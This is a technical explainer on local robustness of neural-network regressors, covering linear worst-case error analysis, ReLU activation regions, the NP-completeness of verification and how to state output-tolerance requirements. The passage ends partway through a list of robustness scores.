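# Local robustness of neural-network regressors: defining it, verifying it, and why linear error analysis is not enough

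## Regression, input errors and the exact answer for linear models

Regression is the task of predicting a continuous number from other numbers, such as a power plant's output from the weather or a bearing's remaining lifetime from its vibration. A regressor is a trained model that does this, whereas a classifier picks a label from a fixed list. Many regressors are neural networks. Their inputs often come from instruments, so the values are usually slightly off. A regressor is locally robust at a given point if its prediction stays within a stated limit when the input changes slightly around that point. This is hard to check for a neural network, but for a linear model a few lines of algebra give the exact answer. Most of the vocabulary used for neural networks comes from the linear case.

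### Random errors and worst-case errors

*Evaluation of measurement data* (Joint Committee for Guides in Metrology, 2008), the standard international guide to measurement uncertainty, divides error into a random part and a systematic part. Random error comes from unpredictable variation between repeated readings. Its expected value is zero, so averaging more readings usually reduces it. Averaging does not reduce systematic error, such as when a thermometer always reads 0.3 °C high, but an operator who knows about the error can correct for it.

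The usual measure of a random error is its standard deviation. A worst-case analysis uses no probabilities. It assumes only a limit on the error, for instance that the thermometer is never off by more than 0.5 °C, and finds the error within that limit that would move the prediction furthest. The result covers both unnoticed systematic errors and deliberate changes by an attacker.

JCGM discourages "safe" figures of this kind because overstating uncertainty can lead people to buy better instruments than they need or throw away good products, and because a maximum error bound has no clear meaning in a formula that expects a standard deviation. These objections are fair when someone else will use the reported measurement in a further calculation. They are weaker when the question is whether a single bad reading could push a prediction past a limit, which can't be determined from a standard deviation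 alone.

### Norms and balls

Write the input as x = (x₁, …, xₙ) and a change to it as d = (d₁, …, dₙ). Limiting the change requires a single number for its size, which is what a norm provides. Three are common:

- The L∞ norm is the largest of the |dᵢ|.
- The L2 norm is the ordinary length, √(d₁² + … + dₙ²).
- The L1 norm is the sum |d₁| + … + |dₙ|.

For d = (0.3, −0.4), the L∞, L2 and L1 norms are 0.4, 0.5 and 0.7. The ball of radius ε around an input x₀ contains every input x for which x − x₀ has norm at most ε. With two inputs, the L∞ ball is a square, the L2 ball a disc and the L1 ball a diamond. The L∞ ball suits instruments best because it allows every reading to be off by up to ε at the same time, whereas the other two limit the combined error across readings.

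The perturbation set contains all the changed inputs considered around the given one, and a ball like this is the most common choice. The ball's radius ε is called the input radius. The worst-case deviation is the largest change in the prediction over the perturbation set.

### Feed-forward ReLU networks

A feed-forward ReLU network is a chain of layers. In the notation of *SART* (2026), a paper on verifying such networks, each hidden layer takes the vector a from the previous layer and computes z = Wa + b, where W is a matrix of weights and b is a vector of constants called biases. This is an affine map, meaning a linear map plus a constant. The layer then applies the rectified linear unit (ReLU), max(z, 0), to each entry of z, which sets negative entries to zero. The last layer applies an affine map without a ReLU to produce the prediction.

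Here is a network small enough to work through by hand:

f(x₁, x₂) = ReLU(x₁ + x₂) − 3·ReLU(x₁ − x₂) + ReLU(x₂ − x₁)

The network has two inputs, three hidden neurons and no biases. At the input (0.9, 1.0) the neurons receive 1.9, −0.1 and 0.1. The ReLU turns these into 1.9, 0 and 0.1, so f = 1.9 − 3·0 + 0.1 = 2.0.

The only non-linear operation in the network is max(z, 0). Without it, a network of any depth would be an ordinary linear model, because a composition of affine maps is affine. Even a tiny network that uses it can compute a function that no linear model can, such as max(x₁, x₂) = max(x₁ − x₂, 0) + x₂, an example from *Verification of Neural Networks (Lecture Notes)* (2026).

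### The exact answer for a linear model

A linear regressor predicts ŷ = b + β·x, where β·x stands for β₁x₁ + … + βₙxₙ. Change the input from x to x + d, and the prediction changes by

(b + β·(x + d)) − (b + β·x) = β·d.

The original input x does not appear in β·d, so a given change d has the same effect at every input. The effect is also proportional to the change, so doubling the change doubles the effect. Because β·d is a sum with one term per input variable, an analyst can calculate each variable's effect separately and add the results. These properties hold exactly for changes of any size.

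Suppose now that each input may move by up to ε. Then

|β·d| ≤ |β₁||d₁| + … + |βₙ||dₙ| ≤ ε(|β₁| + … + |βₙ|).

The deviation reaches this bound when every input with a positive coefficient rises by ε and every input with a negative coefficient falls by ε. The worst-case deviation is therefore exactly ε times the sum of the |βᵢ|, or ε‖β‖₁.

For other balls, the worst case uses a different norm of β. The dual norm ‖β‖\* is the largest value of |β·d| over all d with norm at most 1 (*Regularization properties of adversarially-trained linear regression* (2023) uses the same definition). Scaling d by ε gives a worst case of ε‖β‖\* for a ball of radius ε. Ribeiro and Schön (2022), in *Overparameterized Linear Regression under Adversarial Attacks*, derive the dual norms from Hölder's inequality, which bounds |β·d| by the product of a norm of β and a norm of d. The dual of L∞ is L1, as above. L2 is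 its own dual, and the worst change points along β. The dual of L1 is L∞, because the most damaging change puts all of ε on the input with the largest |βᵢ|.

For random errors, let d have mean zero and covariance matrix Σ, which holds the variance of each error on its diagonal and the covariances between errors elsewhere. The movement β·d then also has mean zero, and its variance is

E[(β·d)²] = βᵀ E[ddᵀ] β = βᵀΣβ.

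If the errors are independent with standard deviations σᵢ, this reduces to β₁²σ₁² + … + βₙ²σₙ². Wrongly assuming independence can greatly understate the uncertainty. In an example from JCGM, a laboratory calibrates ten 1,000 Ω resistors against one standard resistor, whose uncertainty is 0.1 Ω, and connects them in series. All ten share the same error, so the uncertainty of the total is 10 × 0.1 = 1 Ω. Treating the errors as independent would give √10 × 0.1 ≈ 0.32 Ω.

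### A worked example: the output of a power plant

UCI Machine Learning Repository's *Combined Cycle Power Plant* (2014) is a public dataset of 9,568 records from a plant that ran at full load between 2006 and 2011. The task is to predict the net hourly electrical output from four hourly averages: temperature T, exhaust vacuum V, ambient pressure P and relative humidity H. According to *Least Squares Wavelet-based Estimation for Additive Regression Models using Non Equally-Spaced Designs* (2018), which lists the units, the output varied between 420.26 and 495.76 MW. An ordinary least-squares fit gives roughly

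ŷ = 454.6 − 1.978·T − 0.234·V + 0.062·P − 0.158·H.

The error limits in the following table are assumptions, chosen for illustration.

| Input | Coefficient | Assumed error limit | Largest effect on ŷ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Temperature | −1.978 MW per °C | 0.5 °C | 0.989 MW |
| Exhaust vacuum | −0.234 MW per cm Hg | 0.5 cm Hg | 0.117 MW |
| Pressure | 0.062 MW per mbar | 1 mbar | 0.062 MW |
| Humidity | −0.158 MW per percentage point | 3 points | 0.474 MW |
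| All four together | | | 1.642 MW |

The worst-case deviation is 1.64 MW, about 2% of the range of observed outputs. The prediction rises by that much when the temperature, vacuum and humidity readings are at their lower error limits and the pressure reading is at its upper limit. The worst-case deviation is the same in cold and hot weather. Temperature accounts for 60% of it, so a more accurate thermometer would reduce it most.

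For the random version, suppose each error is equally likely to fall anywhere within its limits. JCGM assigns such an error a variance of a²/3, where a is the limit. If the four errors are independent, the standard deviation of the prediction is

√((0.989² + 0.117² + 0.062² + 0.474²)/3) ≈ 0.64 MW,

so the worst case is about two and a half standard deviations out. If the temperature and humidity errors always rose and fell together, the standard deviation would be 0.85 MW. If they always moved in opposite directions it would be 0.31 MW. In that last case the combination behind the 1.64 MW could never occur, and the true worst case would be only 0.69 MW. A perturbation set that ignores a known link between errors is still safe, but it can be very pessimistic.

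The example also shows why ε needs a unit. A temperature error of 0.5 moves the prediction by 0.99 MW if the model uses degrees Celsius, but by 0.55 MW if the same model uses Fahrenheit. As Ribeiro and Schön point out, rescaling an input and its coefficient together leaves every prediction unchanged but alters the norm of β. A sensible fix is to divide each input by its error limit. A single radius ε = 1 then covers all four inputs, and the coefficients equal the effects in the last column of the table, apart from their signs. The largest change in the prediction is again 1.64 MW for the L∞ ball, and it is 1.10 MW for the L2 ball and 0.99 MW for the L1 ball.

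### Linear models can still be fragile

With four inputs, the sum of the |βᵢ| has only four terms, but an image can have thousands of inputs, and each can add to the sum. In *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014) made this argument about classifiers. If n weights have average magnitude m, changing every input by ε can move the output by ε·m·n, even though no single input moves by more than ε. They demonstrated this with logistic regression, which passes a linear score through an S-shaped curve, trained to tell handwritten 3s from 7s. The model got 1.6% of the original images wrong, and 99% wrong after they shifted the pixels by 0.25, on a scale from 0 to 1, in the worst direction. They argued that the same mechanism explains why deep networks are fragile. That claim is less well supported, because *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks*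 (2019) found that the damaging changes cross many of a network's linear pieces.

Random errors of the same size usually change the output much less, because they mostly cancel. If each input independently moves by +ε or −ε with equal probability, the standard deviation of the output is ε‖β‖₂, while the worst-case change is ε‖β‖₁. For n inputs, the ratio ‖β‖₁/‖β‖₂ ranges from 1 to √n. With 10,000 inputs of equal weight, the worst-case change is 100 times the standard deviation.

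Good accuracy does not guarantee robustness either. In a regression example from Ribeiro and Schön, the target y has variance 1, and each of n inputs equals y/√n plus independent noise of variance 1/n. A model with every coefficient equal to 1/√n has a mean squared error of 1/n, which approaches zero as n grows. But the coefficients' norm ‖β‖₁ is √n, so the worst-case deviation ε√n grows without limit.

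Part of that growth is an artefact of scale, because the inputs get smaller as n rises and a fixed ε becomes very large relative to them. If we set ε to 10% of each input's standard deviation, the worst-case deviation stays at about 0.14 for every n. The typical error still falls from 0.1 with 100 inputs to 0.01 with 10,000, so the worst case rises from 1.4 to 14 times the typical error. This still supports the weaker conclusion that a low test error gives very little information about the worst case.

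Whether a change to a model makes it more or less robust can depend on the norm. In simulations by Ribeiro and Schön, adding inputs to a model that already had more inputs than training examples made it less robust to L∞ changes but more robust to L2 changes. The fitting method they used spreads weight thinly over many inputs, so ‖β‖₂ falls while ‖β‖₁ does not.

If a linear model has prediction error e, the worst input error within the ball raises the absolute error to |e| + ε‖β‖\*. Training can reduce this worst-case error by minimising its square directly. Stefansson, Vävinggren and Ribeiro (2026), in *Distributionally robust linear regression through the lens of adversarial training*, show that this approach belongs to the same family as the square-root Lasso, an established method that penalises large coefficients.

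### The first-order formula for non-linear functions

Most formulas in measurement are not linear, and the standard response in metrology is to treat them as linear close to the point of interest. The partial derivative ∂f/∂xᵢ at x₀, which metrologists call a sensitivity coefficient, takes the place of βᵢ. For independent errors this gives what JCGM calls the law of propagation of uncertainty:

u²(y) ≈ (∂f/∂x₁)²·u²(x₁) + … + (∂f/∂xₙ)²·u²(xₙ),

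where u is a standard deviation. Correlated errors add covariance terms, just as in βᵀΣβ. The worst-case counterpart is ε times the dual norm of the gradient, the vector of all these derivatives.

Both are approximations because they keep only the first term of a Taylor series. For a square plate with side s = 10 cm, the derivative of the area s² is 20 cm, so the formula gives a change of 2 cm² for an error of 0.1 cm in s. The true changes are +2.01 and −1.99 cm², which is close enough for most purposes. For an error of 5 cm, the formula gives 100 cm², but the true changes are +125 and −75 cm².

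JCGM requires higher-order terms when the non-linearity is significant. Its *Guide to the expression of uncertainty in measurement* (2023) refers users to a Monte Carlo check, which it treats as the gold standard here. The user draws many random inputs, runs them through the function and compares the spread of the outputs with the spread the formula gives. If the two disagree, the user should consider another method. This check concerns random errors, so passing it does not establish the worst case. The formula also relies on the slope at x₀ staying nearly the same across the perturbation set, but in a ReLU network the slope can jump wherever a neuron switches on or off.

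## Why linear error analysis fails for a neural network

The small network from the previous section is enough to show how badly the first-order formula can fail:

f(x₁, x₂) = ReLU(x₁ + x₂) − 3·ReLU(x₁ − x₂) + ReLU(x₂ − x₁)

At (0.9, 1.0) the first and third neurons are on and the second is off, so near this point the network computes (x₁ + x₂) + (x₂ − x₁) = 2x₂, which has gradient (0, 2). If each input can move by up to ε, linear analysis predicts a worst-case deviation of ε(|0| + |2|) = 2ε, which is 0.4 at ε = 0.2.

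The true worst case is at the corner (0.9 + ε, 1.0 − ε), where x₁ is as high as possible and x₂ as low as possible. At this corner, the input to the second neuron is −0.1 + 2ε. Up to ε = 0.05, the neuron stays off and the prediction is 2 − 2ε, which matches the linear formula. Beyond 0.05, the second neuron switches on and the third switches off, so the network computes (x₁ + x₂) − 3(x₁ − x₂) = 4x₂ − 2x₁, which equals 2.2 − 6ε at the corner. The worst-case deviation is therefore 2ε up to ε = 0.05 and 6ε − 0.2 beyond it.

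| ε | Linear prediction | True worst-case deviation | True output range |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 1.9 to 2.1 |
| 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.4 | 1.6 to 2.2 |
| 0.2 | 0.4 | 1.0 | 1.0 to 2.4 |

The network has none of the convenient properties of a linear model. Doubling the input error from 0.05 to 0.1 quadruples the output error. Raising x₁ alone by 0.2 lowers the prediction by 0.2, even though the gradient with respect to x₁ is zero. The effects of the two inputs are also not additive. Lowering x₂ alone by 0.2 lowers the prediction by 0.6, so the separate effects sum to 0.8, but making both changes together lowers it by 1.0.

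The deviation also depends on where the input is. At (0.5, 1.0) the network has the same prediction, 2.0, and the same gradient, (0, 2), but no neuron switches within 0.2 of that input, so the worst-case deviation equals the linear estimate of 0.4. An analyst who looked only at the prediction and the gradient could not tell the two inputs apart.

### Each activation pattern has its own formula

An activation pattern records which neurons are on and which are off. Hanin and Rolnick (2019), in *Deep ReLU Networks Have Surprisingly Few Activation Patterns*, call the set of inputs that share a pattern an activation region. Within a region, neurons that are on pass their input through unchanged and the rest output zero. This leaves only affine maps, so the whole network is affine there. The output is continuous across the border between two regions, but its slope can change abruptly.

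Three neurons could in principle have 2³ = 8 patterns. Since x₁ − x₂ and x₂ − x₁ always have opposite signs, only four of them occupy any area:

| Neurons that are on | Where | Formula | Gradient |
|---|---|---|---|
| First and third | x₁ < x₂, positive sum | 2x₂ | (0, 2) |
| First and second | x₁ > x₂, positive sum | 4x₂ − 2x₁ | (−2, 4) |
| Third only | x₁ < x₂, negative sum | x₂ − x₁ | (−1, 1) |
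| Second only | x₁ > x₂, negative sum | 3x₂ − 3x₁ | (−3, 3) |

The square of radius 0.2 around (0.9, 1.0) overlaps the first two regions. The second covers only 28% of the square but contains the worst case. The network's gradient in that region has an L1 norm of 2 + 4 = 6, which gives the 6ε in the deviation curve.

### The radius within which linear analysis is exact

Linear analysis is exact as long as no neuron switches, and it is easy to calculate how far that is. Let zⱼ be the input to neuron j, before the ReLU. While the pattern stays fixed, zⱼ is an affine function of the network's inputs, so the linear result from the previous section applies to it: a change of up to ε in each input moves zⱼ by at most ε‖∇zⱼ‖₁. The neuron can't switch until this reaches |zⱼ|. The first switch therefore happens at the radius

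r = the smallest value of |zⱼ| / ‖∇zⱼ‖₁ over all neurons.

The formula also works for deep networks, because no unit switches within distance r, so every gradient stays valid. In the example, the three ratios are 1.9/2 = 0.95, 0.1/2 = 0.05 and 0.1/2 = 0.05, so r = 0.05. *Complexity of Linear Regions in Deep Networks* (Hanin and Rolnick, 2019) gives the same formula for Euclidean distance, with the L2 norm in place of the L1 norm. In the example, that version gives 0.1/√2 ≈ 0.07.

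This radius is safe but sometimes smaller than necessary, because neurons can switch without changing the network's slope. If the coefficient −3 in the network were −1, the second and third neurons would still switch at x₁ = x₂, but their combined contribution would be x₂ − x₁ on both sides. The network would then equal 2x₂ wherever x₁ + x₂ is positive, and linear analysis would be exact up to a radius of 0.95.

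For larger networks the radius tends to be tiny. Hanin and Rolnick measured the L2 distance to the nearest border in networks trained on images of handwritten digits. Throughout training, the average stayed roughly between 0.4/n and 1.5/n, where n is the number of neurons. For 200 neurons that is between 0.002 and 0.0075, and the radius for an L∞ ball is never larger than the L2 distance. Real input errors will often be larger than these distances, so an analyst should expect some neurons to switch. How much that matters depends on how much the slope changes, which r does not measure.

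### Smooth activation functions

Some networks use a smooth activation function such as tanh, an S-shaped curve between −1 and 1. Their slope changes gradually, so Taylor's theorem limits the error of the linear formula. For an L2 ball of radius ε,

|f(x₀ + d) − f(x₀) − ∇f(x₀)·d| ≤ ½Mε²,

where M is a bound on the curvature, meaning the size of the second derivative in any direction. The worst-case deviation then differs from the linear prediction by at most ½Mε².

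The theorem requires f to have second derivatives, and M has to hold everywhere in the ball, not only at x₀. For a network with one hidden layer of tanh neurons, M is easy to find, because the second derivative of tanh never exceeds 0.77 in size. If neuron j has input weights wⱼ and output weight vⱼ, the error of the linear formula over an L∞ ball is at most

½ · 0.77 · ε² · (|v₁|‖w₁‖₁² + |v₂|‖w₂‖₁² + …).

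Suppose we replace each ReLU in the example with tanh and keep the weights. At (0.9, 1.0) with ε = 0.2, the linear prediction of the worst-case deviation is 1.58 and the error bound is 0.31, so the true value must lie between 1.27 and 1.90. This bound proves that linear analysis works well here, and the true value is 1.56.

The bound doesn't apply to a ReLU network, which has no second derivative where a neuron switches. Smoothing the corner slightly doesn't help much. The function ln(1 + e^(βz))/β approaches ReLU as β grows, but its largest second derivative is β/4, so the error bound also grows without limit. Deep smooth networks have a milder version of this problem, since M depends on the curvature of every layer and can be far too large to be useful.

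### Random errors can shift the average prediction

Random input errors with mean zero do not change a linear model's average prediction, but they can change a neural network's. Suppose x₂ is exactly 1.0 and x₁ reads 0.2 too high or 0.2 too low with equal probability. The example network predicts 1.8 in the first case and 2.0 in the second. The average prediction is therefore 1.9, but the correct prediction is 2.0.

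This happens because the function bends. Where it bends downwards, an error in one direction lowers the output more than an equal error in the other direction raises it, so symmetric noise lowers the average output. Where it bends upwards, symmetric noise raises the average. For example, errors of +5 and −5 cm in the side of the square plate from the previous section raise its average area by 25 cm².

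If both inputs of the network have independent errors spread evenly over ±0.2, the average prediction falls by about 0.056. That is small next to the worst case of 1.0, but it behaves like a systematic error. Running a thousand noisy readings through the network and averaging the predictions will give a value close to 1.94, not 2.0. Averaging the readings first and running the network once avoids the problem.

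### The number of activation patterns

Since each region has a linear formula, one could find the exact worst case by solving a small linear problem in every region that overlaps the perturbation set. We did this for the example, which had only two such regions, but the method can become impractical for larger networks because N neurons can have up to 2ᴺ activation patterns.

In some networks, the number of linear regions grows exponentially with depth. *Compelling ReLU Networks to Exhibit Exponentially Many Linear Regions at Initialization* (2023) describes how to initialize a network four neurons wide and d layers deep with 2ᵈ regions. But such networks need carefully chosen weights. A known network of 3n + 4 neurons computes a sawtooth with 2ⁿ teeth, and most of the teeth disappeared when Hanin and Rolnick added a little random noise to its weights.

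Ordinary networks have far fewer regions than the maximum. Hanin and Rolnick showed that the average number in a randomly initialised network is at most roughly Nⁿ/n! for N neurons and n inputs, regardless of depth, provided that N is much larger than n. They also counted regions on two-dimensional slices through the input space during training. The count started near N²/2 and changed little, even when they trained networks to memorise random data.

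For a regressor with few inputs, this count is far smaller than 2ᴺ. With 100 neurons and 4 inputs, Nⁿ/n! is about 4 million, whereas 2¹⁰⁰ is about 10³⁰. With 20 inputs, Nⁿ/n! rises to about 4 × 10²¹, and once there are more inputs than neurons, the limit goes back to 2ᴺ. These counts cover a large part of the input space, so a small perturbation set may overlap only a few of the regions.

### Deciding a bound is NP-complete

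A cleverer method might avoid going through the regions one by one, but there is strong reason to think that no method can be fast for every network. The problem is to decide whether any permitted input to a ReLU network can produce an output in a given set. In a search for a counterexample, that set contains the outputs that break the tolerance. Katz, Barrett and colleagues (2017) argued in *Reluplex* that this problem is NP-complete. This means that a "yes" answer is easy to check given the right evidence, and that a fast method for solving the problem would also give a fast method for every other problem whose "yes" answers can be checked easily in this way. Nobody has found such a method, and most computer scientists believe that none exists.

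The proof turns logical formulas into networks. It starts from a problem called 3-SAT, which asks whether a formula such as (A or B or not C) and (not A or C or D) can be made true by some choice of true and false for its variables. Each bracket is a clause with three terms. Write 1 for true and 0 for false. Then:

- "not a" is 1 − a.
- "a or b or c" is 1 − ReLU(1 − a − b − c), which is 0 if all three are 0, and 1 otherwise.
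- "and" is the sum of the clause values, which equals the number of clauses only if every clause is true.

A network built from these parts can output the number of clauses exactly when the formula can be true.

That argument assumes inputs of exactly 0 or 1, but a network's inputs can also be fractions. Katz and colleagues added neurons meant to rule fractions out. Sälzer and Lange (2022), in *Reachability in Simple Neural Networks*, found that these neurons allow every value between 0 and 1, and repaired the proof. Their replacement computes |a − ½| for an input a, as ReLU(a − ½) + ReLU(½ − a). For a between 0 and 1, this equals ½ only when a is exactly 0 or 1.

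They also fixed the other half of the proof, which has to show that a "yes" answer is easy to check. Katz and colleagues had used the input itself as the evidence, without showing that it can always be written in a reasonable number of digits. Sälzer and Lange used the activation pattern instead. The hard part is finding the right pattern, because once it is fixed, all the constraints are linear and linear programming can find a suitable input quickly.

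A single hidden layer and a single output are enough to make the problem this hard. A two-variable version of Sälzer and Lange's construction shows how it works. Take the formula (A or B) and (not A or not B), which is true when exactly one of the variables is true. The matching network is

g(a, b) = |a − ½| + |b − ½| − ReLU(1 − a − b) − ReLU(a + b − 1).

The first two terms add up to 1 only at the four corners of the square. Each of the other two subtracts 1 at a corner where its clause is false. So g reaches 1 only at (1, 0) and (0, 1). Adding the clauses (A or not B) and (not A or B) subtracts ReLU(b − a) and ReLU(a − b). The four clauses contradict each other, and the largest value of g falls to 0. Proving that this regressor's output always stays below 1 is the same task as proving that the formula can never be true.

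Here there are only four corners to check, but n variables give 2ⁿ. (Formulas with two terms per clause happen to have a fast method. With three terms, nobody knows one.)

An approximate answer is also hard to compute in general. In *Parameterized Hardness of Zonotope Containment and Neural Network Verification*, Froese, Grillo and colleagues (2025) proved that approximating a ReLU network's maximum output to within any constant factor is NP-hard, meaning at least as hard as the NP-complete problems. For a fixed depth, methods that go through all the regions take time that is a power of the number of neurons, with an exponent that grows in proportion to the number of inputs. They also showed that no method can do fundamentally better, under a standard assumption about how hard 3-SAT is.

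Soltanalian (2026) showed in *Random Parameter Noise Does Not Make Exact ReLU Verification Easy* that the hard cases remain hard under small noise in the weights, so they do not depend on perfect tuning as the sawtooth does. He built networks from 3-SAT formulas and added random noise with a standard deviation of about 0.0005 to every weight. The noise almost never changed the correct answer to the verification question. Under another standard assumption, this means no exact method can be fast on average over the noise for every starting network.

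### What hardness does not imply for small input errors

NP-completeness is about the worst possible network. Soltanalian states that his result does not show that typical trained networks are hard. Katz and colleagues proved several properties of aircraft collision-avoidance networks with 300 ReLU neurons each. Going through all 2³⁰⁰ patterns would have been infeasible, but they didn't need to because their solver could ignore many of the neurons.

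There is a more specific reason for optimism about local robustness. Sälzer and Lange note that the problem takes only polynomial time if the number of ReLU neurons stays below a fixed limit. Only unstable neurons, whose input can be either positive or negative within the perturbation set, count towards that limit, because the others are effectively linear there. With k unstable neurons, there are at most 2ᵏ activation patterns to check, each with one linear program. The example network has no unstable neurons for ε below 0.05 and two at ε = 0.2. Shrinking ε cannot increase k, and k usually reaches zero when ε is small enough.

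A problem's difficulty depends on the size of ε relative to the distances at which the network's neurons switch, so a small ε does not by itself make a problem easy. The network g above, for example, uses inputs between 0 and 1, a radius of 0.5 around the centre. If we shrink that square by a factor of 1,000, multiply the first-layer weights by 1,000 and adjust the biases to match, we get exactly the same problem with ε = 0.0005.

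In a deep network, finding exactly which neurons are unstable can be as hard as the original problem. The bounding methods covered later are quick and conservative. They may label a stable neuron unstable, but never the reverse.

### Are neural networks too linear?

The problems described so far arise because neural networks are not linear, but Goodfellow and colleagues attributed the networks' fragility to their being nearly linear. They argued that people design ReLU networks to behave this way because it makes them easier to train. As evidence, they changed every pixel of handwritten digits by 0.25 in the direction given by the sign of the gradient. This single step made a non-linear network misclassify 89.4% of the images. *A Boundary Tilting Persepective on the Phenomenon of Adversarial Examples* (2016) described this explanation as generally accepted.

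*Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* tests the linear explanation directly. The method follows the straight line from an original image to the damaging version and finds every point where the network's formula changes. In its strictest form, the linear explanation implies that both images lie in the same linear piece, but the line crossed many pieces, as the previous section noted. For one set of normally trained classifiers, the paper reports that the damaging direction had a median of 1.36 times as many pieces per unit of distance as a random direction.

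A linear approximation would still be fine if the many pieces had nearly the same slope, so the researchers compared the gradient at the original image with the gradients along the line. They found an average difference of more than 250%. Networks trained to resist such changes had up to five times fewer pieces, so in these experiments the more robust networks were also more linear. That is hard to reconcile with the idea that too much linearity causes the fragility, though it doesn't show whether linearity produces robustness or the reverse.

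The two sides seem to be partly answering different questions, one about how large the deviation is and the other about how hard it is to calculate. A linear model's worst-case deviation can be huge but is always easy to calculate. If we divide the output of a network like g by a million, its deviation becomes negligible, but deciding whether that deviation can reach one millionth is as hard as the original problem.

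The success of the gradient step shows that the local slope often points in a harmful direction, but not that it predicts the size of the harm. In the example network at ε = 0.2, following the gradient means lowering x₂ and leaving x₁ alone. This changes the prediction by 0.6, whereas the linear estimate is 0.4 and the true worst case is 1.0. An error of this size matters for a regressor because its tolerance is a number, while a classifier's user may only need to know that a harmful change exists.

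### A linear model with a proved margin

Linear analysis can still be useful if someone proves how far the network strays from the linear formula. In the example, wherever x₁ + x₂ is positive,

f(x₁, x₂) = 2x₂ − 2·ReLU(x₁ − x₂).

Over the square of radius 0.2, x₁ − x₂ is at most 0.3, so f always lies between 2x₂ − 0.6 and 2x₂. Since 2x₂ runs from 1.6 to 2.4, the output must lie between 1.0 and 2.4. This range is exact because 2x₂ is smallest and x₁ − x₂ is largest at the same corner. Usually the two extremes fall at different points, and the resulting range is too wide but still contains every possible output.

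LinearizeNN, a set of test problems in an annual competition for verification tools, requires this kind of proof for a larger network. The network, described in *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025), steers an aircraft along a taxiway using camera images. To avoid thousands of pixel inputs, its designers joined the controller to a second network that generates the images. The combined network has about 203,000 parameters but only four inputs: the aircraft's sideways position, its heading error, and two numbers that represent variation in the surroundings.

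Ali Arjomandbigdeli and Stanley Bak, who proposed the benchmark, had approximated the controller by a set of linear models, each for its own region of inputs. For each region, the tool must decide whether

A·x + b + L ≤ f(x) ≤ A·x + b + U

holds for every input x, where A·x + b is the linear model and L and U are the lower and upper margins. A proof makes the linear model safe to use in that region, as long as the user adds the margins. A counterexample shows that the margins are too narrow or that the region is too large. Either way, the tool has to reason about every input in the region, so checking the margin is itself a verification problem of the kind that Katz and colleagues studied.

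## Writing the robustness requirement

A verification tool can only check an exactly stated requirement, and most published definitions of robustness are for classifiers. *On the Extreme Variance of Certified Local Robustness Across Model Seeds* (2026) gives the usual definition, that a classifier is locally robust at x if it picks the same label for every input within distance ε of x. This definition needs no separate output tolerance, because the classifier's scores can change without changing the label as long as the same label scores highest.

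A regressor has no such borders. As Yu, Yu and colleagues (2024), in *Cauchy-Schwarz Divergence Information Bottleneck for Regression*, put it, regression has "no natural margins". Nearly every change in the input changes the prediction at least a little, and usually it should. Demanding the same output throughout the ball would rule out every regressor that is not constant there. Mohr, Drainas and Geist (2021), in *Assessment of Neural Networks for Stream-Water-Temperature Prediction*, therefore limited the size of the change instead. The requirement becomes

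|f(x′) − f(x)| ≤ δ for every x′ in the perturbation set,

where δ is the output tolerance. In other words, the worst-case deviation must be at most δ.

At (0.9, 1.0) with ε = 0.2, the example network's prediction can fall by up to 1.0 and rise by up to 0.4, so the network meets this requirement for δ = 1.0 but not for δ = 0.5. If only overestimates are dangerous, as they may be when predicting a bearing's remaining life, a more suitable requirement is a one-sided limit such as f(x′) − f(x) ≤ 0.5, which the network meets.

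### Absolute or relative tolerance

An absolute tolerance is a fixed amount in the output's unit, such as 2 MW. It suits cases where the harm depends on the absolute size of the error. A relative tolerance, such as 5% of the prediction, suits outputs that vary over several orders of magnitude, because no fixed amount would be sensible for both the smallest and the largest.

A relative tolerance shrinks to zero as the prediction approaches zero. It also depends on where zero is on the scale. A 5% tolerance at 10 °C is 0.5 °C, but the same temperature is 283 K, and 5% of that is 14 K. For the power plant in the first section, a 5% tolerance is looser than it sounds, because 5% of a typical output is about 23 MW, almost a third of the 75.5 MW range over which the output varied.

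### The model's own prediction or the true value

The requirement above compares f(x′) with f(x), the model's own prediction at the original input. *Hierarchical Testing with Rabbit Optimization for Industrial Cyber-Physical Systems* (2025) instead requires every prediction of remaining life in the neighbourhood to lie within an error margin of the true value y. Yu and colleagues define stability by the model's own prediction, but their attack searches for the input that gives the largest loss against y.

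The triangle inequality connects the two:

|f(x′) − y| ≤ |f(x′) − f(x)| + |f(x) − y|.

With ε = 0.1, the example network's output ranges from 1.6 to 2.2. It moves at most 0.4 from the original prediction of 2.0, so the network passes with δ = 0.5 if the requirement limits change from that prediction. The other version limits the distance from the true value. If the true value is 2.2, the largest error is 0.6 and the network fails, although 0.2 of that error was there before any input changed. If the true value is 1.9, the largest error is 0.3 and the network passes.

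Comparing with the model's own prediction requires no true value, so an engineer can do it for any input, including a new reading during operation. It also separates sensitivity from accuracy. However, a useless model that always predicts the same number passes.

Comparing the output with the true value exposes such a model, but the comparison makes sense only if the true value stays the same throughout the perturbation set. This holds for measurement errors, because a faulty thermometer does not change the river's temperature. If the river really gets warmer, the true value changes too, and a comparison with the old value penalises a model that correctly predicts the new one.

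### How far each input may move

A single ε works when all inputs share a unit, as pixels do. Sensor inputs usually need separate limits, |x′ᵢ − xᵢ| ≤ εᵢ, which turn the L∞ ball into a box with unequal sides.

Some requirements express each limit as a percentage of the reading. This is convenient when a manufacturer quotes an instrument's accuracy that way, but it allows no perturbation of an input that reads exactly zero. Percentages also cause a problem when an engineer checks a live prediction, because accuracy figures usually describe how far the reading can be from the true value, while the engineer has to centre the perturbation set on the reading. If the true load is 100 and the sensor reads 95, the error is 5%, but a set that extends 5% either side of the reading reaches only 99.75 and misses the true load. The radius would need to be about 5.3% of the reading to include it. A fixed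 ε avoids this problem because it is the same size around either value.

### Several outputs

The simplest rule for a network with several outputs is that each must stay within its own tolerance, and outputs in different units need different tolerances. In *Creating a Formally Verified Neural Network for Autonomous Navigation* by Bukhari, Flinkow and colleagues (2024), a network finds the centre of a track in a small robot car's camera image. Its two outputs are the horizontal and vertical coordinates of the centre. The requirement uses the L∞ norm for both inputs and outputs, so neither coordinate may move by more than δ.

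Pal and Johnson (2022), in *Safety and Robustness Verification of Autoencoder-Based Regression Models using the NNV Tool*, proposed two scores that distinguish a failure in one output from a failure in all of them, which an all-or-nothing verdict does not. An autoencoder is a network that learns to reproduce its input. Theirs reconstructs a sensor signal of 100 time steps before the signal reaches a controller, and the fault they studied was a single short spike.

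- **Percentage robustness** is the share of time steps at which the computed output range stays within the tolerance around the undisturbed signal.
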